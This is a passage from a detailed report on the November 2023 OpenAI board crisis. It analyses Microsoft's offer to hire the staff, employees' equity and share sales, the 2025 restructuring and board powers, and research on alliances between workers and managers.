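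But the research would probably have carried on at Microsoft. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, written during the crisis, explains that Microsoft already had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, including its source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run). The licence's main exception was artificial general intelligence. Researchers who moved to Microsoft could therefore have continued from the existing models instead of building new ones, as they would have had to do at Google. Microsoft also owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models.

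The exception for AGI might have protected some future system, but it did not cover the models that OpenAI had in November 2023. Reports of the trial differ on when the exception ended. Piedmont Exedra dates Microsoft's rights to AGI to the 2025 restructuring, while Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, places them in the 2023 partnership agreement. Stratechery still described the exception as in force in November 2023, which fits the 2025 date.

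The researchers would have worked for Microsoft, whose responsibility, Nadella told the court, was to its shareholders. OpenAI's directors would have had no say over Altman or his products.

Toner's testimony supports this explanation. According to Luciano-Adams, she said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She also said that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner was defending her own conduct, but her account carries some weight because she had been more willing than anyone to contemplate OpenAI's destruction.

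The board also had less freedom to wind up or sell the business than its control of the nonprofit suggests. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 under which "major decisions", including any merger or dissolution, needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it had an effective veto. A Microsoft executive later testified that its approval rights covered the 2025 restructuring, which suggests they were still in force in 2023. If so, the directors could dismiss a chief executive without Microsoft's consent but would have needed it to merge the company with Anthropic.

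Some people thought a mass departure might still have served the mission, because the employees keenest to build quickly would have left and those who stayed could have rebuilt a more careful organisation. In *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023), Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, said that splitting up OpenAI's talent would slow innovation if the value lay in having it all in one place. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected scattered teams to create more competition, which would have worried directors who feared a race. But the staff would have scattered much less if most of them had gone to Microsoft together. Nadella testified that he had made the offer partly to stop recruiters from hiring them away one by one.

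### Could the board have called a bluff?

The directors could have kept Shear and waited for people to resign. There was a reasonable case for this, since the signatories had made no binding promise and most had not seen written terms from Microsoft. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that employees had not wanted to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. SemiAnalysis also mentioned the view that people hoping to get rich at a start-up would not want to join such a large company.

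In the worked example, the engineer would prefer to stay if she thought her colleagues would stay. The directors might have encouraged that belief by publishing their evidence against Altman, or by having someone independent poll each employee confidentially about whether they intended to leave. The poll would have removed the fear of appearing on a short list of non-signers. The board could also have offered to protect employees' pay, although it would have needed investors' money to protect the value of their equity.

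However, there are good reasons to think that many would have left. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman, "expressing loyalty to them, and saying they will resign". He was repeating what he had heard, and Microsoft was hardly neutral. But these employees spoke up before most of their colleagues had signed anything, so they did not make their promises under the pressure of a nearly complete list. Pachocki and several other researchers had already resigned without waiting for a letter.

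The board also had to consider how much it would lose if it guessed wrong. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the directors counted keeping their authority and most of the staff as a gain of 1 compared with giving in, and losing the research team to Microsoft as a loss of 3. Holding out would make sense only if the chance of losing the team was below 25 per cent, so the directors could have believed that the staff were probably bluffing and still have been right to settle.

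The threat was believable even if the board did not expect all 747 employees to leave at first. If a few hundred researchers and engineers had gone, many of the others would have followed, because their equity would have lost most of its value and no longer given them a reason to stay. Waiting could also have made matters worse for the board, because Scott's promise about pay on Tuesday removed one doubt that might have kept people from leaving.

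The threat was probably part bluff. A committed group seems likely to have left, and the rest would have watched to see how many went. The directors could not find out how large the group was without risking the departure they feared. A settlement let them keep D'Angelo on the board and obtain an investigation of Altman.

### Inflection and Windsurf

Four months later, in March 2024, Microsoft did hire most of the roughly 70 employees of another AI company, the start-up Inflection AI, along with two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft reportedly agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Fortune (2024) compared the deal with the unused plan for OpenAI, which observers had said would amount to an acquisition without the usual scrutiny from competition regulators.

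The Inflection deal shows that Microsoft was willing and able to absorb a working research team, so its offer in November 2023 was serious. But OpenAI had about eleven times as many employees as Inflection. Inflection's leaders had also agreed to the move, and the licence fee gave its investors a reason to accept it, whereas OpenAI's board would have lost its staff against its will. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, though it then allowed it. Stratechery's view that the OpenAI plan carried no risk of an antitrust lawsuit now looks too confident.

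The coding company Windsurf shows what can happen to employees left out of such an offer. In July 2025 Google hired its chief executive, Varun Mohan, another co-founder and a group of researchers, and agreed to pay about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence to Windsurf's technology. Most of the roughly 250 employees stayed behind. For a few days they did not know what their equity would be worth or whether the company would survive. Another start-up, Cognition, then agreed to buy what was left and said every remaining employee would share in the proceeds. Within weeks it laid off about 30 people and offered buyouts to the others.

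After Windsurf, an employee has good reason to ask whom a rival would hire before she signs a threat to resign. If the rival wants only 40 researchers, the sales and support staff may do better by siding with the board, because a mass departure would leave them with the worst outcome in the table. OpenAI's staff avoided this split because Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them.

### A larger company and richer offers

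A similar offer would be far harder to make now. OpenAI employs several thousand people, and Luciano-Adams puts its value in May 2026 at $852 billion, compared with about $86 billion in the tender offer of November 2023. If the cost of hiring everyone had risen in proportion, Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion would now be about $250 billion. This is a rough guide, since employees have sold some of their equity and investors now own more of the company. But very few companies could promise anything on that scale over a weekend.

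Growth also changes the threshold problem. In a company of 770, many employees know somebody on the leadership team and can judge what their colleagues will do. In a company of several thousand, a public list may matter even more, but people in distant departments have less reason to trust each other's promises. The board might also survive the loss of many employees if enough researchers stayed. A rival would then need to hire only the few hundred people whose work was hardest to replace.

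Recruiters have been competing for OpenAI's researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that offers of that size were for a small number of senior roles. Meta did hire several OpenAI researchers that summer, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, who became chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. In 2026 OpenAI rehired researchers who had left to help found Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up.

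A researcher with such an offer faces a simpler calculation than the engineer did in 2023. If Meta will pay her $20 million and her equity is worth at most $5 million, she gains financially by leaving whatever her colleagues do, so her threat to resign is very easy to believe. But she may leave without making any demand of the board, and a board that wants to keep her would have to address her pay before changing the chief executive could satisfy her.

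These individual offers could weaken collective action. In 2023 the staff had one destination, Microsoft, which had offered their preferred leader a job and had rights to OpenAI's models. Today one researcher might choose Meta while her colleague prefers Google or a start-up, and neither needs the other to come. They would also leave OpenAI's code behind. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's technology, though GeekWire reported from the trial that the two companies had recently made it non-exclusive.

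A board that dismissed a popular chief executive now might therefore lose its most sought-after researchers steadily instead of receiving one letter with a deadline. It would have more time to explain its decision and might persuade some of them to stay. But it would have no single group to settle with, and reinstating the chief executive would not bring back researchers who had already started work elsewhere.

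## What OpenAI employees own and when they can sell it

OpenAI employees cannot sell their equity for most of the year, which anyone threatening to resign has to consider. This was true of the profit participation units they held in November 2023 and is still true of the ordinary stock that has replaced them, because OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

### From grant to sale

As part of their pay, employees received units that vested over several years. VestedGrant, a website about start-up equity, describes an engineer who joined in 2023 with 300 units. A quarter were to vest after one year and the rest in quarterly instalments. This is weak evidence because the engineer is anonymous, but it is consistent with the one-year wait that, according to Walker, OpenAI abolished in December 2025.

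Unlike holders of stock options, employees with these units never pay an exercise price. When they sell, they typically owe capital gains tax on the proceeds, which is often lower than the tax on salary, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by the wealth manager Aspiriant.

The units had no market price. In a tender offer, the buyers and OpenAI agreed on a valuation for the whole company, and the price of a unit followed from that. If the valuation is $27 billion and there are 270 million units and similar claims in total, each is worth $100 and the engineer's 10,000 are worth $1 million. (The number of units is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. In reality different holders had different caps, so not every claim was worth the same.)

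The cap limited how far the price of a unit could rise. For people who joined in 2023, it was reportedly ten times the value of the units when they received them, so a unit worth $100 then could never pay more than $1,000. A buyer who paid $900 for that unit would risk $900 to gain at most $100, so the price would probably have stopped rising well below the cap.

OpenAI would also have paid some holders before others, according to *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* by the investor research firm Sacra. The earliest investors and employees would have received profits first, up to 100 times their stake. Microsoft would then have received most of the profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and would have continued to share in them until it reached its own cap. OpenAI's revenue in 2023 was only about $1 billion, so an engineer who joined that year could not expect a distribution soon.

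She could instead sell her units, but only if a tender offer was open and OpenAI allowed her to take part. New employees reportedly had to wait two years before they could sell.

### What the nonprofit could do to the value of a unit

The nonprofit's board could make units less valuable without taking any away. It could reinvest all of the company's cash in research, and because its duty to the mission came first, it could also delay a product or turn down a profitable contract.

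OpenAI had also committed that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If OpenAI had built AGI, the directors could have decided not to sell it. The units would then have been a claim on the profits of less advanced products, just when employees might have expected to become very rich.

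These powers might not have mattered for years, but the directors could also affect the price of a unit immediately. Buyers in a tender offer would pay less if they thought OpenAI was about to lose its leaders or researchers, and the board's dismissal of Altman gave them reason to worry about both.

### The sale that was pending in November 2023

OpenAI completed a tender offer in spring 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported that investors had bought units at a valuation of about $27 billion, when the company had about 400 employees. In October 2023 The Information reported that Thrive Capital was leading a new purchase at a valuation of $80 billion or more, at least three times the spring valuation and over 60 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. The valuation was later put at about $86 billion. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of equity, and possibly more, from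 employees and other holders.

At these prices, a holding worth $1 million in the spring would be worth 86 ÷ 27 × $1 million, or about $3.2 million, if the total number of units had stayed the same. But OpenAI was hiring quickly and giving units to new employees, which diluted everybody else's share. If the total had grown by 10 per cent, the holding would have been worth about $2.9 million.

The sale was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman, and could have closed as early as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected no sale or a lower price. That night the site reported that the sale appeared safe because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. OpenAI's products and revenue had not changed in those two days, so the sale's prospects seem to have depended on who would run the company. After Altman's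 reinstatement, the sale resumed at an $86 billion valuation, according to The Information.

How much an employee could lose depended on how the sale failed. Suppose our engineer had 10,000 vested units and planned to sell 3,000 for about $956,000. If the investors only postponed the purchase, she would have to wait for her money but would still own the units. If they offered the spring price of $100 a unit instead, her 3,000 units would sell for $300,000, and the value of her whole holding would fall from about $3.2 million to $1 million. If most of her colleagues left for Microsoft, there might be no buyers at any price.

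The planned purchase covered only about 1.2 per cent of the company. Spread evenly over 770 employees, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each, though some of it would have gone to other holders. So most of what the staff stood to lose was the paper value of units they would have kept anyway. The sale still mattered for those units because employees had no other recent price for them.

Many employees had nothing to sell. The staff had grown from about 400 in the spring to about 770 in November, so at least 370 people, nearly half of the staff, had been at OpenAI for less than a year. Units began to vest only after a year, so none of theirs had vested. These employees could lose the future value of their grants, but they had no December payment to lose.

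### The sales since then

OpenAI's staff have been able to sell equity at least four more times. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes the rules for a sale to the Japanese investment group SoftBank in late 2024. The main accounts for 2025 are *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) and The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* covers the 2026 sale.

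| Date | Size | Valuation | Buyer | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | About $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | Current and former employees with equity granted more than two years earlier | $10 million |
| Mid-2025 | $1 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank | Employees (further conditions not reported) | Not reported |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Investors including Thrive and SoftBank | Current and former employees who had held their shares for at least two years | $30 million |
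| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | Current and former employees | Not reported |

In late 2024, OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff, but only about 400 current and former employees qualified to sell shares to SoftBank. They held $2 billion of eligible stock, and SoftBank had agreed to buy no more than $1.6 billion. In case people wanted to sell more than that, OpenAI gave priority to current employees, who could sell up to $10 million each, and guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. In June, OpenAI had said that both groups would take part equally, after criticism of older rules that penalised people who had joined competitors and allowed the company to exclude its critics.

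More than 600 people sold shares in October 2025. OpenAI had raised the per-person limit from $10 million to $30 million at the investors' request, according to The Decoder, and about 75 people sold the full amount. Together they received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total, and the others averaged about $8 million each.

In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares with its own money, which could matter in another dispute like the one in November 2023. Thrive was ready then to complete its purchase of their shares if Altman returned, so employees had a financial reason to want him back. If OpenAI is the buyer, its directors could dismiss a chief executive and still promise to complete the sale at the agreed price.

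However, employees might doubt that the company could afford to keep that promise. OpenAI was spending billions of dollars more than it earned each month, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. It would still need outside investors to replace the cash, and those investors might also want the old chief executive back.

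### How the units became stock

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would give up the capped structure and published a letter from Altman to employees explaining the plan. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* includes the company's explanation that the old structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, and the stock that replaced the units can rise in value without limit.

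By then, the caps were close to limiting returns. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a rough calculation for the first investors. If OpenAI was worth no more than $3 billion in 2019, they would have reached their cap of 100 times their investment at a valuation of $300 billion. This ignores dilution, which would have delayed reaching the cap.

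An employee who received units at the $27 billion valuation with a cap of ten times would have reached her cap at a valuation of $270 billion, before accounting for dilution. SoftBank bought employees' shares at a higher valuation, $300 billion, in 2025.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to profits above the caps. In return it received 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It is hard to tell whether this was a fair exchange. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the full terms of the warrant.

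### What share the staff hold

When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI. Current and former employees and other investors held another 47 per cent, according to OpenAI, which did not give a separate figure for staff.

An ownership table that circulated in April 2026 puts SoftBank's share of OpenAI at 11.66 per cent. Particle's *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain* describes the table as a reconstructed spreadsheet that the investor Sheel Mohnot had posted, so it is not an official record. Subtracting SoftBank's share from 47 per cent leaves about 35 per cent for employees, former employees and every other investor, so the staff's own share must be smaller. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 probably diluted it further.

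Individual holdings vary widely. Brockman testified that he owned shares worth roughly $30 billion, which was about 3.5 per cent of the company at the $852 billion valuation. Altman had no equity and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Across about 4,000 employees, an average of $1.5 million comes to roughly $6 billion, close to the size of each of the last two large sales.

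Newer employees usually have restricted stock units instead of converted profit participation units. Aspiriant warns that they may owe income tax on the stock units at a sale or listing, and often have to sell some shares immediately to pay it. A newer employee therefore keeps less from a grant of the same size than a colleague who pays capital gains tax on older equity.

### Votes, directors and the chief executive

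Staff still cannot elect OpenAI's directors, because the Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to create most other kinds of shares that can vote for directors.

According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate of incorporation, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but without the Foundation, the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or two directors on a board of seven.

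It is not clear how many votes the staff's shares carry, and restricted stock units usually carry none until the company delivers the shares. Even if every share had one vote, the 47 per cent that staff and other investors held in October 2025 would have been well short of the two-thirds needed to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. They would have needed Microsoft's support, which would have brought them to 74 per cent, and the Foundation would still have chosen the replacement.

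The board of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, has the power to dismiss the chief executive. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. After the restructuring, the board had seven directors: Altman and six whom OpenAI counts as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. Under the usual majority rule, four votes would be enough to dismiss Altman.

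The Foundation could also replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss Altman. But the company's seven directors also sat on the Foundation's board, along with Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, so this power adds little protection if they are reluctant to act. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes them as largely deferring to Altman. OpenAI agreed that one more director would leave the company's board within a year and serve only on the Foundation's.

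The directors also have to treat the staff's financial interests differently now. Under the memorandum, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide on safety and security issues. On other matters they have to balance the two.

If the directors found that a chief executive had hidden safety test results, they would arguably have to ignore the value of employees' shares when deciding whether to dismiss him. They would have to consider that value if they thought he was running the business badly. Under the old operating agreement, the mission came first in both cases.

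### The delayed listing

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. According to Mint, citing the research firm PitchBook, finance chief Sarah Friar preferred to wait until 2027 to list, while Altman leaned towards September 2026 at a valuation of $1 trillion. Walter (2026) reported in *OpenAI-Aktie* that some observers took the August buyback as a sign that a listing was not imminent.

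In the autumn OpenAI tried to raise more money privately. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On 1 December Exame reported that OpenAI was still struggling to complete a round of up to $20 billion at that valuation, having hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

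Employees will probably have to wait longer than that to sell on the stock market. Companies usually make existing shareholders sign a lock-up agreement, which stops them from selling for a set period after the listing, often about six months. If OpenAI listed in June 2027 with a six-month lock-up, employees could not sell on the market until December, four years after the Thrive sale was due to close.

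### Whether cashing out makes it easier to dissent

An employee who has sold $10 million of stock can afford to lose her job. Suppose she had $12 million of vested shares before the sale and kept $2 million. If a dispute with the board then halved the share price, it would cost her $1 million, rather than the $6 million she would have lost without selling. She could resign in protest at a decision by the chief executive, or support an unpopular board against most of her colleagues, without risking most of her savings. She would also keep her vested shares if she left, and former employees have been able to take part in the large sales.

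OpenAI's share sales can also give employees a reason to stay quiet and wait. Clark describes such sales as an important way for start-ups to keep talented staff. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* argues that repeated tender offers are becoming part of the vesting schedule. Augment does business in private-company shares, so it has an interest in making these sales look important, but its argument is consistent with Clark's report that sellers in the October 2025 sale needed at least two years at the company. If the same rule applies next time, an employee who resigns after 18 months may keep her vested shares but be unable to sell them.

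The rising price makes waiting to sell more attractive. An employee who kept $10 million of stock in October 2025 would have had about $17 million by August 2026, before dilution. She might reasonably expect an even higher price at the next sale, but OpenAI sets the rules for each one. Even if OpenAI never excludes anyone for criticising it, an employee who knows that it could may stay quiet until she has her money.

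Which of these effects is stronger for a particular employee depends on whether she cares more about having enough money or about what she could still lose. An engineer with $200 million of stock who sells $30 million never needs to work again, but she still has $170 million at stake. She might feel free to speak, or she might be more cautious than a colleague who has sold everything.

The sales probably do more to encourage the staff as a whole to wait. Even if all 600 or so sellers in October 2025 had been current employees, they would have been only about 15 per cent of the 4,000 people Fore counted four months later. The rest had either not sold or not yet qualified. The people with the most financial freedom were mostly long-serving employees, who are likely to have closer ties to the company's leaders than recent recruits do. No direct evidence shows whether people who have sold stock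 are more willing to criticise OpenAI or to leave in protest.

A listing would weaken OpenAI's control over when employees can sell, because once the lock-up ended they could do so without waiting for a tender offer, subject to insider trading rules. But it would also give them a public share price, so they could see within minutes of the market opening how much a board decision had cost them, instead of having to guess as they did in November 2023.

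## Whether equity sets staff against a mission board

OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money if Altman did not return, but they may have signed the letter for other reasons. If equity did turn them against the board, every AI company that pays its staff in equity and answers to a mission board has the same weakness.

The argument is that equity leads employees to side with the chief executive in a dispute with a mission board. Their equity becomes more valuable when the company grows and investors agree to pay more for its shares, and employees credit the chief executive with both. A mission board may have to give up growth or investment for the sake of the mission.

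Equity can set staff against a mission board even if nobody is greedy or mistaken. Suppose a board wants to delay a product for six months, which would reduce the company's value by $10 billion and spare the public $30 billion of expected harm. If employees own a fifth of the company, together they lose $2 billion, or about $2.6 million each in a company of 770. If the benefit is spread evenly over eight billion people, each employee's share is less than $4. The delay is right for the public, but employees who consider only their own finances would oppose it.

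### Growth, investors and Altman

An employee's equity unit at OpenAI was worth what buyers in the next tender offer would pay, and the company's valuation had roughly tripled since the spring. Employees gain when new investors agree to a higher price, not simply when the company raises money. If a company worth $80 billion sells $20 billion of new claims at the current price, it is worth $100 billion afterwards, but each existing unit is worth the same as before. Employees therefore have a financial interest in whoever can persuade investors to pay more.

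There is less evidence that employees credited Altman with this. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI's lawyers played recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that company leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary. Both women had serious doubts about Altman, so they could think the company needed the money without thinking that only he could raise it. But employees did not have to admire Altman's fundraising to see that they stood to gain financially from his return, because Thrive was ready to complete the tender offer if he came back and had promised nothing if he didn't.

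A board's mission can require it to sacrifice money. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, said a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reports that McCauley testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors".

However, the directors did not describe Altman's dismissal as sacrificing the company for the mission. In an interview in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said they had concluded that a new chief executive would be best for both the mission and OpenAI as an organisation. Shear said the reason for the dismissal was not a "specific disagreement on safety", according to Star Tribune's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*. Taylor later said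 that WilmerHale's review had ruled out product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as reasons for the decision.

Toner's main complaint was that the directors could not believe what Altman told them. She said he had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so safety had some bearing on the dispute. But the staff had to choose between their equity and four directors' judgement of Altman's honesty, not between their equity and a safer product, and the directors had told them almost nothing about that judgement. November 2023 is therefore a weaker test of the argument than the number of signatures suggests.

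Almost all employees sided with Altman, as the argument predicts. But Sutskever also had a valuable stake, and he still voted to remove Altman. If equity influenced Sutskever at all, it did so only after the executives had warned that the company would be destroyed.

### Other reasons to sign

Many employees may simply have wanted to work for Altman. Money doesn't easily explain why Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on the first evening, before there was a letter to sign or a job at Microsoft to go to, because leaving put the value of their own equity at risk. But signing the letter is much weaker evidence of loyalty than resigning. Murati's name was first on the letter, and Khaleej Times reports that she later testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos".

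An employee who disliked Altman and owned no equity could still have objected to the directors publicly accusing him without giving an example. Even Shear, whom they had just appointed, said they had handled the process and communications "very badly". Toner said the directors had told almost nobody in advance because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine them. That explains why they kept the dismissal secret beforehand, but not why they stayed silent once he knew.

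If employees had wanted only an explanation, though, they could have waited for one. Shear promised a written report by an independent investigator within 30 days, and the staff demanded the board's resignation the same day. They may have distrusted any investigator chosen by Shear, whom the board had appointed, or thought the company would not last 30 days.

Fear of a collapse would have led many people to sign even without equity. An employee could lose her job, team, project and perhaps her visa. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that day that OpenAI would be "a shell of what it once was" if the people behind its products left. Toner said that people inside the company had heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing or the company's destruction. She pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither.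 Although Toner had more reason than most to blame money, she listed the money that some employees expected from the tender offer alongside their love for their teams, their fear of losing their jobs and their commitment to the work.

She also said that employees were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. On this account, people who had complained about him in private could not oppose his return in public, because he might win. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, was advising Altman that weekend. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* article, describes Lehane urging an aggressive social media campaign and presenting the dismissal as a coup by effective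 altruists, members of a charitable movement in which many people worry about AI.

Toner did not name the frightened employees, and McCauley was passing on what others had told her. Taylor replied to Toner that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, but that doesn't settle whether employees were afraid, because frightened employees would have signed the request too.

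Finally, employees may have believed that Altman's return was better for the mission. They wrote that the board's resignation would "best serve our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public", as InformationWeek quotes their letter, though they attributed this view to the leadership team. The belief was reasonable, because if the research was going to continue under Altman either way, it was arguably safer inside a company that a nonprofit controlled than inside Microsoft. Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's work on keeping very capable AI under human control. Leike had as much reason as anyone at the company to want a board that took safety seriously, yet he said publicly on 20 November that the board should resign.

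Other safety staff were less comfortable with the result. Rosie Campbell, who later worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Musk's lawsuit, and one called Altman a "person of low integrity" (Goldman 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). These examples show that working at OpenAI did not make everyone a permanent ally of its chief executive. But people who leave a company are more likely to be unhappy with it, so the former employees' views in 2025 are weak evidence of what the 747 signatories thought in 2023.

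### Evidence that would separate the motives

Start dates are the best available test. At least 370 of the 770 employees were too new to have any vested units to sell in December. Only 23 employees had not signed by Monday night. Even if all 23 were among the 370, the other 347 signed, or about 94 per cent.

Nearly half of the signatures therefore cannot be explained by the prospect of cashing out in December. That prospect could explain some of the others, but many people with vested units could not have sold either, because employees reportedly had to wait two years before selling. Equity could still have influenced new employees, because a collapse would have made their unvested grants worthless.

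| Comparison | Result that would support the equity argument | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of holding | People with larger holdings signed sooner than colleagues in similar jobs | Nobody has published holdings alongside signatures |
| Start date | People who could sell in December signed sooner than people who could not | At least 94 per cent of the newest staff signed, but their place in the order is unknown |
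| Team | Safety staff signed as quickly as other staff with similar holdings | Only individual cases, such as Leike |

The order of signing would be more useful than the final list, because only 23 people are missing from the list, which leaves very little variation to explain. The order would also help separate those who signed out of conviction from those who signed under pressure. OpenAI has the equity records, and whoever organised the letter presumably had the times of the signatures. As far as is publicly known, nobody has matched the two sets of records.

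A 2026 petition offers a rough comparison. It asked the American government to pace AI development, and 1,386 people signed it. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that they were about 8 to 10 per cent of employees at the leading AI companies, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. About 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter. That letter was likely to protect the value of their equity, whereas slower AI development could reduce it. But equity may not explain the difference in support. Some employees might have declined to sign the petition because they opposed regulation or doubted that petitions work, and their companies were not about to collapse, as OpenAI seemed to be in 2023.

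On this evidence, equity probably made employees more afraid of a collapse and more willing to act quickly. The fear of a collapse and the board's silence more easily explain the size of the majority, since both affected employees with and without vested units.

### Studies of companies that workers partly own

Economists studied alliances between managers and workers long before OpenAI existed, mostly in companies facing a hostile takeover, in which a buyer seeks control against the managers' wishes. In *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (2005), Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin modeled such an alliance mathematically. Their manager enjoys running the company but owns little of it, so high wages cost him almost nothing. He signs long-term contracts that commit the company to those wages, which makes it less attractive to a buyer who hoped to cut them. If a buyer bids anyway, the workers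 protect the manager by lobbying against the bid and refusing to sell their shares. Pagano and Volpin predicted that wages would be higher where managers own less, and would fall after a takeover.

In 1988, while the investment firm Shamrock was preparing a bid for the camera company Polaroid, Polaroid put about 14 per cent of its shares into an employee ownership plan. Under Delaware law, a hostile buyer needed 85 per cent of the shares to complete a merger without a long delay, so the employees' stake was almost enough to block a quick merger. A Delaware court upheld the plan, and the takeover failed.

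Altman fits the model well, because he owned no equity in OpenAI and his staff were very well paid. But rival companies also pay AI researchers enormous sums, so competition explains the pay at least as well. OpenAI's directors also weren't trying to cut anyone's wages. The part of the model that applies to OpenAI is the idea that workers will defend a manager if they expect to do worse under his replacement.

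In *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (2006), Olubunmi Faleye, Vikas Mehrotra and Randall Morck compared listed American companies in which employees held at least 5 per cent of the shares with other listed companies. The companies with employee ownership invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks, grew more slowly, created fewer jobs and were less productive. The economists argued that workers use their votes to protect their wages as well as their shares, and that a risky investment can endanger those wages. Because the economists could not assign ownership at random, part of the difference may come from the kinds of companies that give workers shares.

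A mission board worried about an AI race might welcome staff who preferred slower growth and fewer risks. Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck observed this caution in workers who lived on their wages. OpenAI's staff had the opposite incentives, because much of their pay came from equity that would be worth a fortune if the company grew, and engineers who lost their jobs could easily find new ones.

*Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (2014), by E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet, found that when listed American companies introduced broad employee share plans covering less than 5 per cent of the shares, both workers and shareholders tended to benefit. The effect was weaker in companies with very many employees, where one person's effort barely changes the share price. Larger plans had little effect on average, because companies often introduced them for reasons such as saving cash or winning the workers'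 help against a takeover.

OpenAI used equity partly to save cash, like some of the companies with large equity plans. Kim and Ouimet's results suggest that a small stake is enough to improve effort and that a larger one may add little. They measured productivity and pay, not whether workers would accept a costly decision, so their results don't show how large a stake a mission board can safely allow.

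All three studies treat shareholders as the people whom an alliance of workers and managers might harm. But at OpenAI, the investors wanted Altman back as much as the staff did. If his return harmed anyone, it harmed the public, who own no shares and whose losses would not appear in a market price. OpenAI's staff also had no votes, so research on how workers use their votes is of little help in understanding a threat to leave.

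### Market Basket in 2014 and 2025

Workers who owned no shares in Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, got its dismissed chief executive reinstated. In June 2014 the board dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, whose side of the family held 49.5 per cent of the company. His cousin Arthur S. Demoulas led the side that held the other 50.5 per cent. The chain had about 25,000 employees and no union.

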